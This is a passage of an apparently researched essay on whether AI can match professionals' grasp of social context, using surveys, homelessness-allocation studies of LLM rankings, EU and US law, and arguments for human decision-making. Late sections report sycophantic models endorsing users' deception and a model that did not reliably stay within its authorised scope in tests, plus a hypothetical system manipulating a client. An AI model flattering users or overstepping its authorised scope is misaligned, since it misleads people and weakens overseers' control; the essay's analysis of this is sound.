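- Format and length multiply everything else, so a repetitive or rambling attempt earns less even if its answer is right.

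An attempt that chooses the correct option and reasons from the story might therefore earn 2.8 (1 + 0.9 + 0.9), while one that chooses the same option but only defends its choice might earn 1.5 (1 + 0.3 + 0.2). The answer counts most early in training, and the reasoning scores count more later.

Wu and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on 700 of the questions and tested them on eight social benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on all eight, six of which came from outside its training material. The 8-billion-parameter model did better overall than the far larger DeepSeek-R1.

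This is a real improvement from very little data, but only the answer score is a check like a leap-year test. The content score comes from a model that learned by comparing attempts with reasoning that o3 wrote after seeing the correct answer. o3 scored below 61% on these questions, so it probably needed to see the answer. But building an explanation to fit a known answer is very close to the fault that Wu and colleagues set out to fix.

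The scoring model agreed with human experts on 87.5% of 200 comparisons. That is good enough to be useful, but it suggests that about one judgement in eight would reward the worse piece of reasoning, a kind of mistake that a leap-year test doesn't make.

All eight benchmarks are multiple choice, which limits what the result shows about forecasts. Reinforcement learning can evidently narrow the gap between code and social judgement on questions about written stories when people have agreed on the answers. Social-R1 provides no evidence that it can do so when people disagree, or when a system has to notice the silence for itself.

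People can supply a check in other areas too. A few hundred examples were enough to teach a small Llama model when taarof applies, and video models learned a good deal about how people see social scenes from judgements of 200 clips. If developers paid for large numbers of answers like these, social abilities might improve faster than the comparison with code implies. Progress would then depend on how many situations people had labelled, and would probably be slowest for small communities that few developers think to ask.

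Some benefits of training on code and mathematics may also carry over to social understanding without any labels. Such training encourages models to reason at length, which helped the 2026 models a great deal on stories with several layers of belief, though it hadn't helped DeepSeek-R1.

Computers can easily record some social outcomes, such as whether a listener donates money or changes an answer on a questionnaire. Developers could train a system using those outcomes as rewards, without an answer key. This would make the system more persuasive, but might not improve its understanding of people.

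### Workers and AI experts rate the same tasks

Workers and the people who build AI may disagree about how much of a job still needs a person. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University asked both groups to rate the same 844 tasks from 104 US occupations. They collected the ratings between January and May 2025. The 1,500 workers rated only tasks they knew from their own jobs. At least two of the 52 AI experts rated each task. The experts were researchers and practitioners with experience building AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

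Both groups used a five-point scale of human involvement:

| Level | Part played by the person |
|---|---|
| H1 | None; the AI handles the whole task |
| H2 | Minimal input, to get the best performance |
| H3 | Equal partner; together they do better than either alone |
| H4 | Input without which the AI can't complete the task |
| H5 | Continuous involvement |

In 45.2% of occupations, the level workers most often wanted was H3. They generally preferred more human involvement than the experts thought necessary, and Shao and colleagues expect this difference to cause friction as AI improves.

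The difference between the workers' and experts' answers can't quite be read as a disagreement about what AI can do, because the workers' answers may also reflect what they want. Workers rated how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", but the researchers describe these responses as the level workers desire. Someone who expects AI to botch the task and someone who enjoys doing it could both answer 5. The experts were judging what current systems made feasible.

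The experts didn't agree closely with one another either. Their ratings of human involvement scored 0.51 on a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. If people who build these systems differ that much about which tasks still need a person, a worker who disagrees with their average rating isn't necessarily misinformed.

Workers' own explanations help separate wishes from predictions. In the survey, 28% of workers expressed fear, concern or other negative feelings when asked how they imagined using AI in their daily work. Of these, 45% didn't trust AI to be accurate, capable or reliable, 23% feared losing their jobs, and 16.3% mentioned AI's lack of human qualities. The most common worry was therefore distrust of AI's performance, which a better system could in principle remove.

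The complaint about human qualities is harder to classify because it covered both the loss of a "human touch", which a more capable system might partly make up for, and the wish to keep control over decisions, which such a system could not satisfy. An AI system sorted the spoken answers into these groups, so the percentages are approximate.

Shao and colleagues matched each task with the skills it uses, then compared how well those skills pay with how much human involvement they require. Analysing information pays well but requires less human involvement, while interpersonal and organisational skills require more than their pay would suggest. The researchers see this as an early sign of where human work is heading, though it rests on what people expected in early 2025 and not on observed changes in their work.

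The study also left out work that people can't do on a computer, so it could cover a social worker's case notes but not her visit to the mother. If it had covered visits, the workers, at least, would presumably have rated human involvement as more important.

The OECD reached a similar ranking without asking workers. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares the abilities that each occupation requires with AI's current level on the nine OECD scales, and calls the difference the AI Capability Gap. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work. It is largest for occupations that require contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding, complex decisions and responsibility. The measure is meant to help people think about the next five to ten years, but it doesn't estimate when AI will close the gap. That would require an estimate of how fast AI is improving on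 each scale.

Responsibility differs from the other items on that list because getting better at interpreting behaviour doesn't make an AI system answerable to a court or a professional regulator. Progress in AI may therefore be unable to close part of the gap for social work. The other items depend on how accurately the OECD has rated current systems, and its published ratings are almost two years old.

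### Doctors who make the final call

Surveys of practitioners tend to cover usefulness and trust, not when AI will match human social understanding. In Social Work England's research, for example, fewer than half of respondents were optimistic that AI could help with decisions. Interviews involve far fewer people, but they give a better idea of why professionals want to keep the final say.

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers for *From Tool to Agent*, each for about 90 minutes at their workplace. Six were physicians, including two radiologists. Their AI systems suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies, and the physicians decided what to do. One of the radiologists said, "The human is still the gold standard. We make the final call."

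By contrast, bank staff in the same study had to explain to customers the loan decisions that software had made. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers remain accountable for an outcome after some or all of the authority over it has moved to an AI system.

That gives professionals a reason to want the final say that has little to do with how well AI understands people. A social worker who will have to explain to the family, her manager and perhaps an inquiry why a referral was closed has good cause to insist on making the decision herself. She might cite AI's poor grasp of context as her reason and still feel the same about a system that understood context perfectly. The sample is very small, and the physicians' tools read scans or suggested diagnoses rather than interpreting people's silences. But a survey limited to whether AI is good enough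 would miss this motive.

### Why they disagree

Researchers and practitioners disagree partly about which people AI has to match. McKinsey's experts estimated when AI would meet two standards, and the radiologist's "gold standard" is stricter than either. If the doctor's judgement defines the right answer, an AI system can at best agree with the doctor, and every disagreement counts as the system's mistake.

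The two groups also see different evidence. Researchers usually test a model directly, sometimes within weeks of its release, on questions with agreed answers. Practitioners use whatever their employer has bought, which may run on an older model and do a much narrower job, such as transcribing visits. A researcher who has watched a 2026 model work out what one person thinks another believes and a social worker who has corrected a faulty transcript could both be accurately describing the AI they have seen.

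Tests that require agreed answers may miss much of what practitioners worry about. In the video test where timing was the weakest ability, five researchers had to agree on every answer. Such requirements make a test fair, but they also tend to remove situations that sensible people read differently, the same situations in which professionals most need judgement.

Experience of unusual cases could divide the two groups even if they agreed on every test score. In this invented example, an AI system is better than a professional at ordinary cases and worse at unusual ones:

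| | Ordinary cases correct | Unusual cases correct | Overall, if 5% are unusual | Overall, if 30% are unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 97% | 60% | 95% | 86% |
| Professional | 93% | 80% | 92% | 89% |

A researcher who tests the AI system and the professional on a general sample, with 5% unusual cases, will find that the AI system performs better. A specialist whose colleagues refer difficult families to her may see 30% unusual cases, and she will find that the professional performs better. With these figures, the two perform equally well when one case in six is unusual.

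Neither is misreading the evidence, though the specialist would be wrong to assume that her caseload is typical. Her memory may also mislead her, because the families that AI would have misjudged are likely to be more memorable than the routine ones it would have handled well. The researcher may not know how many unusual cases an agency sees, or which families they involve. If most of these cases come from one minority community, a high overall score could hide a serious failure.

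Finally, both sides have something to gain. Professionals may want to protect their jobs, status and control over their work, and job loss was the second most common concern among the worried workers in the Stanford study. AI companies raise money on the promise of rapid progress. McKinsey says that no outside business or government commissions or funds its institute's research, but the firm's partners, who advise companies on how to use AI, pay for it. The AI experts in the Stanford study were also rating the kind of system they build.

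People's claims can be true even when they serve their interests, but claims that go against those interests deserve some extra weight. The Stanford workers were positive about automating 46.1% of the tasks they rated, even after the survey prompted them to think about losing their jobs, so it is harder to dismiss their reluctance about the rest as self-protection. McKinsey would presumably gain if its clients believed that AI could soon do almost any kind of work, yet Yee and colleagues still consider reading a student's expression largely beyond AI's abilities.

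## The argument that professionals must decide until AI catches up

A social worker can defend her right to decide what the mother's silence meant without forecasting anything. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Good decisions in this work depend on social and cultural context.
2. AI grasps that context less well than the professional does.
3. Whoever grasps it better should have the final say.
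4. The professional should therefore have the final say until AI grasps context as well as she does.

Studies can test the claims about context and about who understands it better. The claim that whoever understands it better should have the final say is a view about authority, and people who make the argument rarely state it. But they rely on it when they say that professionals should decide "until" AI catches up. If understanding context earns the final say, then an AI system that comes to understand it better than the social worker should have the final say instead of her.

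*What Machines Can't Do (Yet) in Real Work Settings*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article that draws on 30 case studies of people working alongside AI, makes nearly this argument. It says that AI "doesn't yet understand the broader context" of a business or a task, and acknowledges that its list of limits may seem quaint to a reader in 2032.

Others who appeal to context want a more permanent role for professionals. In *When AI Sees, Yet Cannot Judge*, Truscott (2025) points out that a patient's "tone, posture, silence, or glance" can change the course of treatment. He thinks only human intuition can pick up some of these cues, so he doesn't expect AI to catch up. He also objects on principle, because he wants a person to answer for any harm.

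Virginia Tech makes a popular version of this argument for social work in *Where high-stakes AI needs human judgment*, a sponsored article on the news site Axios. The article claims that real-world judgment "often depends on context the data doesn't capture", and cites as evidence three studies of homelessness services by Virginia Tech computer scientist Sanmay Das and his colleagues.

### Which decisions needed discretion

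The studies concern St. Louis, Missouri, where caseworkers could send a homeless household to an emergency shelter, which offers short stays, or to transitional housing, which offers longer stays with support but has far fewer places. Caseworkers had two reasonable aims that could conflict. Federal guidelines often required them to put the most vulnerable households first, but funders judged their agencies by how many households stayed out of homelessness, which gave caseworkers a reason to favour the households that would gain most from the help.

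*Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) examined 12,546 assignments from 2007 to 2014, when the city had no formula for deciding who got which kind of help. The researchers first looked for simple rules, with at most four levels of yes-or-no questions, that would reproduce the caseworkers' choices. One rule gave transitional housing to households headed by men who earned $666.50 a month or less and either had called the hotline before or were under 23. Rules like this matched 76% of the assignments.

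Most of these decisions could therefore have come from a few facts on file. If good decisions depend on a subtler grasp of context, the evidence for that should lie in the other 24%, which the researchers treated as the caseworkers' discretion. They looked closely at 688 households that the rules would have sent to a shelter but that got transitional housing, and at 749 that went the other way. For each household, a statistical model had estimated

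benefit = P(return to homelessness | shelter) − P(return to homelessness | transitional housing)

If a household had a 50% chance of becoming homeless again after a shelter and a 30% chance after transitional housing, its benefit would be 20 percentage points. The researchers compared each group's average benefit with the averages of 1,000 random groups of the same size, drawn from households for which the rules had made the same prediction.

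The households that caseworkers moved up to transitional housing had an average estimated benefit well above the normal range for the random groups. The caseworkers had never seen these estimates, so they seem to have had a sense of who would gain.

The caseworkers did less well with the households they moved down. The average for these households was at the 34th percentile of the random groups, so they stood to lose about as much as any others that the rules would have sent to transitional housing. The caseworkers showed no clear skill at choosing those who could best manage without it, although Virginia Tech's article describes them as helping some households "without meaningfully harming" the others.

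### Was the context really missing from the data?

The study is also weak evidence that caseworkers used context that the data didn't capture. The estimated benefit depends only on what the agencies had recorded, so judged by that estimate, caseworkers could at best match the statistical model at sorting households.

A more complex program using the same 34 recorded facts predicted the assignments much better than the simple rules did. Given one household that went to a shelter and one that didn't, it could tell which one went to a shelter about 95% of the time, compared with 76% for the simple rules. For transitional housing, the figures were 94% and 87%. Much of what looked like discretion apparently followed patterns in the recorded facts.

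Some of the caseworkers' exceptions may have had little to do with the household. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) found in *Budgeting Discretion* that caseworkers made more exceptions in favour of a service when places in it had recently come free. Exceptions were also most common on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, though the researchers note that staffing and intake schedules could explain this timing.

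Their explanation is that a caseworker can make only so many exceptions. Suppose she has one left and two weeks in which to use it. She should use it this week only if the gain is larger than what she can expect from saving it for next week. If there is a 50% chance that next week offers no gain, and otherwise the gain averages 10 points, waiting is worth 5 points on average, so she should use the exception now for any gain above 5. If she had more exceptions left, she could use one for a smaller gain.

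The same household might get transitional housing one week and a shelter bed another because the number of free places has changed, regardless of how well anyone understood the household. That number is part of the context of a decision, but an agency can easily give it to a computer.

### How the language models chose

In an earlier experiment, 458 people recruited online chose which household in each of ten pairs should get transitional housing. One camp favoured the household at higher risk of becoming homeless again, and the other favoured the household at lower risk. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave the same ten pairs to eight LLMs, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and asked about each pair ten times.

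When given only a prediction of each household's risk, each model followed one aim consistently. Seven favoured the household more likely to stay housed, and GPT-3.5 favoured the one in greater need. When given only facts such as income and disability, a model usually gave the same answer when a pair was repeated, but its answers fit different aims in different pairs. The lay people had been similarly inconsistent.

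The article bases its claim that AI decides like a non-expert on this. But caseworkers didn't judge the ten pairs, and they might have been just as inconsistent.

The researchers also had LLMs rank real households, using questionnaires that 1,584 households in St. Louis had answered between 2021 and 2024. Because the answers were confidential, they couldn't be sent to a commercial model, so the researchers used two small open ones, Llama 3 8B and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. Each model compared a random 40% of all possible pairs, and an algorithm turned its choices into a ranking. The researchers then repeated the process with a new sample of pairs.

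The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two lists are in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The official score is the VI-SPDAT, a points system for measuring vulnerability.

| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 325 | 698 | 561 |
| Llama's two rankings with each other | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek's two rankings with each other | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
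| Llama's rankings with the official score | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek's rankings with the official score | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

Neither model should rank anyone for housing. A family near the top of one list could easily be near the bottom of the next, although nothing in its file had changed. Sampling different pairs explains some of this, but each run still compared each household with well over 100 others.

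Unanswered questions also affected the rankings in odd ways. In one of Llama's rankings of young people, a missing answer about whether an abusive relationship had caused their homelessness counted in the opposite direction from a missing answer about whether running away had caused it. A blank on a form, a bit like the mother's silence, could mean that the person refused to answer, overlooked the question or was never asked.

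The weak match with the official score is less informative. The models had to choose which household to prioritise for transitional housing, with no instruction to put the most vulnerable first. A model that chose households likely to do well, as most of the LLMs did with the ten pairs, would disagree with a vulnerability score even if it understood every household perfectly. The score is also a poor standard. It has fallen out of favour, and critics have found racial bias in it and shown that it predicts outcomes badly.

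The models weren't clearly worse than the official scores at predicting whom the city helped, either. Among single adults, the VI-SPDAT would rank someone who received intensive help above someone who didn't 69% of the time. The figure was 60% for a second official score, 62% for Llama and about 52% for DeepSeek. For families and young people, every score and model was between 51% and 57%, barely better than chance. The researchers point out that who gets help depends heavily on whether suitable housing is available at the time.

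AI and trained caseworkers never did the same task, though Virginia Tech's article presents these findings as a comparison between them. The LLMs and the lay people judged ten pairs on paper. The evidence of the caseworkers' skill comes from records more than a decade old, and the LLM rankings come from small models judging later households. None of the studies tested whether following an AI system's choices would leave more people homeless.

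They do show that some LLMs were far too unstable to make these decisions in 2025. But stronger evidence that AI lags behind professionals in understanding context comes from the tests in which models failed to follow a child's gaze, misjudged when to speak or barely distinguished one society's norms from another's.

### Choosing in circles

Instability is a problem even for a system that understands people well, and an agency can test for it without knowing the right answers. Suppose a model puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. No ranking can be consistent with all three choices, so the households' places will depend on how the algorithm happens to resolve the conflict.

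Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured this with a coefficient from the 1940s:

ζ = 1 − (circular triples found / largest number possible)

Four households form four triples, at most two of which can be circular. If A, B and C form a circle and all three beat D, one triple is circular and ζ = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A judge whose choices are never circular scores 1, and one who tosses a coin for every pair in a large group scores about 0.

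A model could score 1 by shuffling the households at random and answering every comparison according to that order. Its answers within a run would never contradict each other, but they would be useless because each run would produce a different ranking. The researchers therefore also checked how closely the rankings from separate runs agreed.

The researchers tested three small open models on the St. Louis households and on patients arriving at an emergency department. In all four datasets, Llama made the fewest circular judgments and Qwen's rankings were the most consistent across runs. But Qwen also made the most circular judgments in three of the four, so an agency that tested only for circularity or only for consistency could have picked the wrong model. The researchers didn't test the leading commercial models, which may do much better on both tests.

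They also point out that these tests can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. The caseworkers in St. Louis may be an example. Pokharel and colleagues called them consistent because a program could predict their assignments, but the rules it found tended to favour men for transitional housing. The researchers suggest that men may more often have had other problems, such as disability or addiction, but predictability alone doesn't show whether the caseworkers had good reasons. No one gave a caseworker the same household twice, so there is also no human score to compare with the models'.

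### Skill and access to facts

A professional may understand a situation better than an AI system either by interpreting the same information better or by having information the system lacks. A better model would remove only the first advantage. The MIT Sloan article gives an example of each. An insurer's system found a drug in an applicant's medical records that treats nausea in both cancer patients and pregnant women, but it couldn't determine which applied. A university's fundraising system chose donors and wrote to them, but it might have no record that a donor had just lost a relative.

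If the rest of the medical records mentioned a tumour or a due date, the insurer's system lacked skill, and a better model would find the answer. But the fundraising system had no information about the death, and without it even a very tactful person would have sent the same email.

Gaps in skill can close quickly. The article also describes how the clothing retailer Stitch Fix relied on human stylists to interpret customers' notes, such as one from a woman whose husband was returning from a posting overseas, because its recommendation system couldn't use them. A current LLM would have little trouble suggesting an outfit from such a note.

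Skill can't make up for missing facts. Suppose 100 mothers fall silent when a social worker asks about a parenting programme, and their files look the same. Sixty of them mean no, and forty aren't ready to decide. Someone who has only the files can do no better than assume "no" every time and be right about 60 of them. If the social worker knows something unwritten about 50 of the mothers and interprets all of those silences correctly, she needs to be right about only 11 of the others to do better than a perfect reader of the files.

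That makes her case for deciding much stronger than a claim to be good with people, because new models don't weaken it. But writing down what she knows would. Suppose half of the mothers she knows about also meant no. Then 35 of the other 50 would have meant no, and a perfect reader of the files who also had her notes would be right about 85 of the 100.

Written records also leave things out. The form may have no place for a remark the mother made in the car, or she may have asked the social worker not to record it. Some of what a caseworker notices is hard to put into words. Pokharel and colleagues describe caseworkers as using local judgment that "no centralized rule can fully encode", though they can't measure how much from their data, since any such knowledge is by definition missing from the records.

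The professional doesn't always have the advantage. A system connected to the records of a school, a clinic and a housing office might contain a good deal of information about the mother that her social worker has never had time to look up. The caseworker who has known a family for years has often left, and a new one may know less on her first visit than the records contain. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), a study of policymakers in Los Angeles, lists high staff turnover among the problems that affect homeless services well beyond that city.

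### Does understanding earn the final say?

If someone knows something important, that is a good reason to include them in a decision, but it isn't always a reason to let them make it. The mother's neighbour may know exactly why the mother went quiet. An agency should want to hear from the neighbour, but it wouldn't let her decide the case.

Professionals don't usually give the final say to whoever understands the context best, even among themselves. A junior social worker who has visited the mother every week may need the signature of a manager who has never met her. If the mother is an Aboriginal Australian, an Aboriginal colleague with no social work qualification might interpret her silence better than either of them. If the final say belonged to whoever understood the context best, both professionals should already be handing the decision to that colleague.

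Most of them would object that the colleague isn't trained in child protection, has no legal power to decide and wouldn't have to answer for the result. These objections are sensible, but they show that understanding context was never the only qualification. An AI system that matched the social worker's understanding would face the same objections.

A more modest rule might be closer to what professionals believe, namely that nobody should have the final say unless they understand the context at least as well as whoever decides now. This rule still excludes AI for as long as its understanding lags behind. Catching up would remove only that reason for excluding AI, and someone would still have to give a reason for handing over the decision. The rule therefore supports the conclusion that professionals should decide at least until AI catches up, but it leaves open what should happen afterwards.

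### Understanding people and treating them well

Once AI catches up, how it uses its understanding should also matter. A con artist may understand a victim's hopes and fears better than the victim's doctor does. We usually judge how people use their social skill separately from the skill itself, by looking at their record and motives.

LLMs tend to flatter, which is a known weakness here. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more.

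Flattery may require some understanding, because the model must work out what the user wants to hear. Suppose a social worker asked such a system whether the mother's silence was a refusal, in words that suggested the social worker hoped to close the case. The system might agree with her. It could understand the social worker very well and still give her bad advice about the mother.

A capable system may also go beyond its instructions. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

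Even an honest, obedient system may serve the wrong party. Pokharel and colleagues describe an earlier study in which frontline workers and homeless people worried that an algorithm would serve the county's interests and not the needs and safety of the people seeking help. An agency short of money could instruct an AI system to keep enrolment down, and the better the system understood the mother, the more easily it could get her to decline.

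This shows that a test of social understanding, however good, can't settle whether an AI system should decide. The system would also have to match professionals in honesty, obedience and loyalty to the client, which the tests comparing AI with people on beliefs, emotions and norms don't measure. None of this shows that professionals are more trustworthy than AI, since they can also flatter, cut corners and put the budget first.

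### What the law reserves to people

Lawmakers have already reserved some decisions for people. If they had accepted the argument that professionals must decide only until AI catches up, we might expect them to have specified when the restriction ends.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in education, hiring, public benefits and the courts. Article 14, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

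Neither duty applies yet, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. According to the *Article 26* page on the AI Act Documents website, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products.

Other rules go further in some respects. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement. A 2025 Illinois law restricts the use of AI in therapy. Since January 2025, California has restricted how health insurers use AI to decide what care to cover.

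| Rule | What it reserves to people | What AI may still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The power to override or reverse a high-risk system's output | Make decisions that a person is able to reverse |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Make such decisions alone if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents, with safeguards |
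| Illinois therapy law | Therapeutic decisions and conversations, and approval of treatment plans | Help licensed therapists with administrative and supporting work |
| California insurance rules | Denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity | Help to process requests |

None of these four rules ends when AI reaches a stated level of ability. The Illinois law forbids therapists to use AI to detect clients' emotions or mental states, even if the AI does this better than the therapist. California's September 2026 ban on using AI alone to fire workers depends on whether a person takes part in the decision.

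Professional codes can work in the same way. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association tells US lawyers that they can't rely solely on generative AI for tasks that require professional judgment, because lawyers remain responsible for their work. That would still be true if the AI were better at the work.

The rules differ in how much authority they leave to AI. The Illinois and California laws let AI only recommend in the decisions they reserve for professionals. Article 14 of the AI Act seems to let AI decide subject to a human veto, since it requires only that a person can step in. For most high-risk uses, a social worker who could reverse an automatic "declined" decision but never looked at it might satisfy the requirement on paper. That safeguard is weak if reviewers tend to miss errors. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association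 of privacy professionals, quotes an expert who warned that people don't always judge AI's decisions well.

Article 14 is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities can be exempt if lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate. Greater accuracy alone would not qualify a system for the exemption.

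Article 14 requires human oversight in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That is largely a concern about how well systems perform, so the requirement does not show that lawmakers think people should decide however capable AI becomes. The article also ties the amount of oversight to a system's risks and autonomy. Better performance might therefore reduce the oversight a system needs, but any extra autonomy that came with it would increase the need. The Act also allows the Commission to remove a use from the high-risk list if it no longer poses significant risks, which is the nearest thing in these rules to a condition for ending the oversight requirement.

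Lawmakers can also amend a law at any time, so they may have seen no need to include an end date. An expiry clause based on ability would also be very hard to write at present, because it would have to name the ability, the test and the people whom AI must match. A clause for social workers might end the restriction once a system interpreted recorded home visits as well as the median social worker and members of the family's own community. The regulator would then need recordings that families had agreed to share and a way to settle what each silence meant. It would also have to decide whether a system that passed must retake the test after every model update.

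## The argument that humans must decide however capable AI becomes

Suppose a regulator solved those problems, and an AI system passed a fair test of interpreting silences on home visits. Suppose everyone also accepted that it understood the mother at least as well as her social worker did, and that it was honest and loyal to her. Some people would still object to letting it decide whether to close her referral. They object on principle, so their objection doesn't depend on when AI matches human social understanding.

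The law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, want a reason for humans to decide that would hold even if machines made better decisions. They accept that people can sometimes catch disastrous mistakes that machines miss, but they expect this defence of human judgment to "wear thin as technology evolves".

People have offered several such reasons, and often group them under words like "dignity". *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), the most thorough legal critique of the idea, cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using "dignity" in five senses. Huq thinks such words help only when tied to a fuller moral theory. The differences between the reasons matter because a reply to one may not answer the others. For example, compensation from a company might satisfy someone who wants accountability, but not someone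 who wants a person to listen.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

In *AI can recommend; humans must decide*, published in The Star, Ng Kwan Hoong, a Malaysian professor of biomedical imaging, describes an unconscious patient in intensive care. An AI system that has analysed thousands of similar cases recommends withdrawing life support, and the doctors find its analysis sound. Ng thinks the decision is still incomplete, because the system can't take responsibility for what follows.

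Taking responsibility can mean explaining a decision, facing a penalty for a bad one, or living with the result. If a social worker wrongly closes a referral, an inquiry can question her and her regulator can end her career. There is no comparable way to hold an LLM responsible. Deleting it may prevent further mistakes, but it is hard to see that as a punishment.

The usual reply is that courts can hold companies and agencies liable. If an AI system wrongly records a refusal and a child comes to harm, the company that sold it or the agency that used it could have to pay. Either could probably pay far more than a social worker could, and the threat of liability gives them a reason to fix the fault for every later family. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI Bill of Human rights* calls for identifying who is responsible when AI causes harm and providing effective remedies. Company liability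 could meet both demands without a person making the decision.

But a payment doesn't tell the mother why it happened, and a rich company may treat damages as a cost of doing business. An AI system could write her an explanation, but Wu and colleagues found that models often choose first and justify afterwards. Public bodies don't always explain their decisions either. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania repeats examples from Huq's article of official acts that usually come without reasons, such as street stops by police.

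Accountability may also require a person to answer for decisions without requiring her to make each one. A government minister answers to parliament for thousands of decisions by officials she has never met. A director of children's services could answer for an AI system that she chose, tested and can withdraw. If the law instead makes the social worker answer for each referral, it should give her real control over it, since it would be unfair to blame her for something she couldn't prevent. So accountability supports giving a person authority over the AI system, but whether a person must decide each case depends on whom the law makes answerable, which a parliament could change without any improvement in AI.

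### Judges who could be defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their own case on equality between citizens. They argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should also be subject to the effects of such decisions, so that the person judging and the person judged could in principle swap places. They call this role-reversibility.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror who finds a stranger guilty of theft could one day face a jury herself, and this should make her judge with a sense of "there but for the grace of god". An AI system can't go to prison, so they say the legal system will be ready for robot jurors once it puts robots on trial.

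For home visits, the same idea would favour a social worker who has or might have children, because she could lose a child after a visit from another social worker. An AI system has no child to lose, however well it understands what that loss would mean.

But human judges seldom risk suffering what they impose. A judge with a secure salary will almost certainly never be evicted for unpaid rent. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that the roles only have to be reversible, and that they are as long as the same law applies to everyone. That equality before the law has some value, but such a remote chance of eviction may not give the judge much sympathy for the tenant.

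In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) argues that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. Role-reversibility could then be necessary for human judges but not for AI ones. Suppose its purpose is to stop rulers from imposing on others what they would never accept themselves. An AI judge has no home or family to protect, but the officials who set its rules do. A law could require the same system to judge those officials and their families, which would make roles reversible for the people who hold power.

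In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) reply to him that role-reversibility makes it easier to show mercy. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. A computer could produce lighter sentences, perhaps in the same cases as a merciful judge, so their claim must be about what leniency means when it comes from someone who could have been in the defendant's place.

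A prisoner who would get home a year earlier might not care much about that difference. Mercy can also be unfair, since judges may show more of it to people who remind them of themselves. Still, few people would want a legal system in which nobody could make an exception. The international lawyer Shany (2025) takes a similar position on war in *Programmed to Obey*. He opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of combat better than people do. One reason to agree with him is that a soldier may spare an enemy he could lawfully kill.

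### Decisions made by fellow members

A decision can be accurate, and someone can be accountable for it, even if its maker had no right to impose it. On one view of legitimacy, some decisions bind the members of a community only if fellow members make them. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson come close to this view when they describe judgment as a form of self-rule, but being subject to a community's judgment isn't the same as being a member of it. For example, a foreigner living in the United States can face a jury there but can't serve on one.

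An AI system isn't a member either. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat quotes Katherine Forrest, a former US federal judge, as saying that AI "is of us, but not actually us". Forrest thinks the moral code behind the law comes from rules people have agreed on over time.

Communities sometimes choose human decisions over better machine ones. According to Huq, Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and returned to human decisions, which found such pipes far less often. Crews presumably dug up more sound pipes as a result, while defective ones stayed in the ground. If legitimacy comes first, the residents were still entitled to decide how their city should search.

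The main reply is that legitimacy can come from democratic authorisation. The social worker's authority comes from a law that parliament passed and an agency that appointed her. It doesn't depend on her belonging to the mother's community, and she may even be a foreign national. Parliament could authorise an AI system too, publish its rules and withdraw it if voters objected. The people of Flint got their way by pressuring the city's government, and could have used the same pressure to keep the tool.

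Authorising an AI system raises its own difficulty. Forrest warned of "model drift", in which a model built to reflect human values changes in ways its developers would find troubling. A parliament that approved one version would have to decide whether its approval covered the next.

Parliament may also not represent the relevant community. If the mother is an Aboriginal Australian, she might feel that neither the state's AI system nor its social worker has the right to decide about her family. An Aboriginal organisation could then have a more legitimate claim to decide than either.

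### A person who listens

Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into the result. The story mainly supports an argument about performance, since a better check wouldn't have flagged her. But even if the check had been right, Taylor might still have felt that somebody should have listened to her before turning her away. People who defend human authority on grounds of recognition think an agency owes her that, whatever the outcome.

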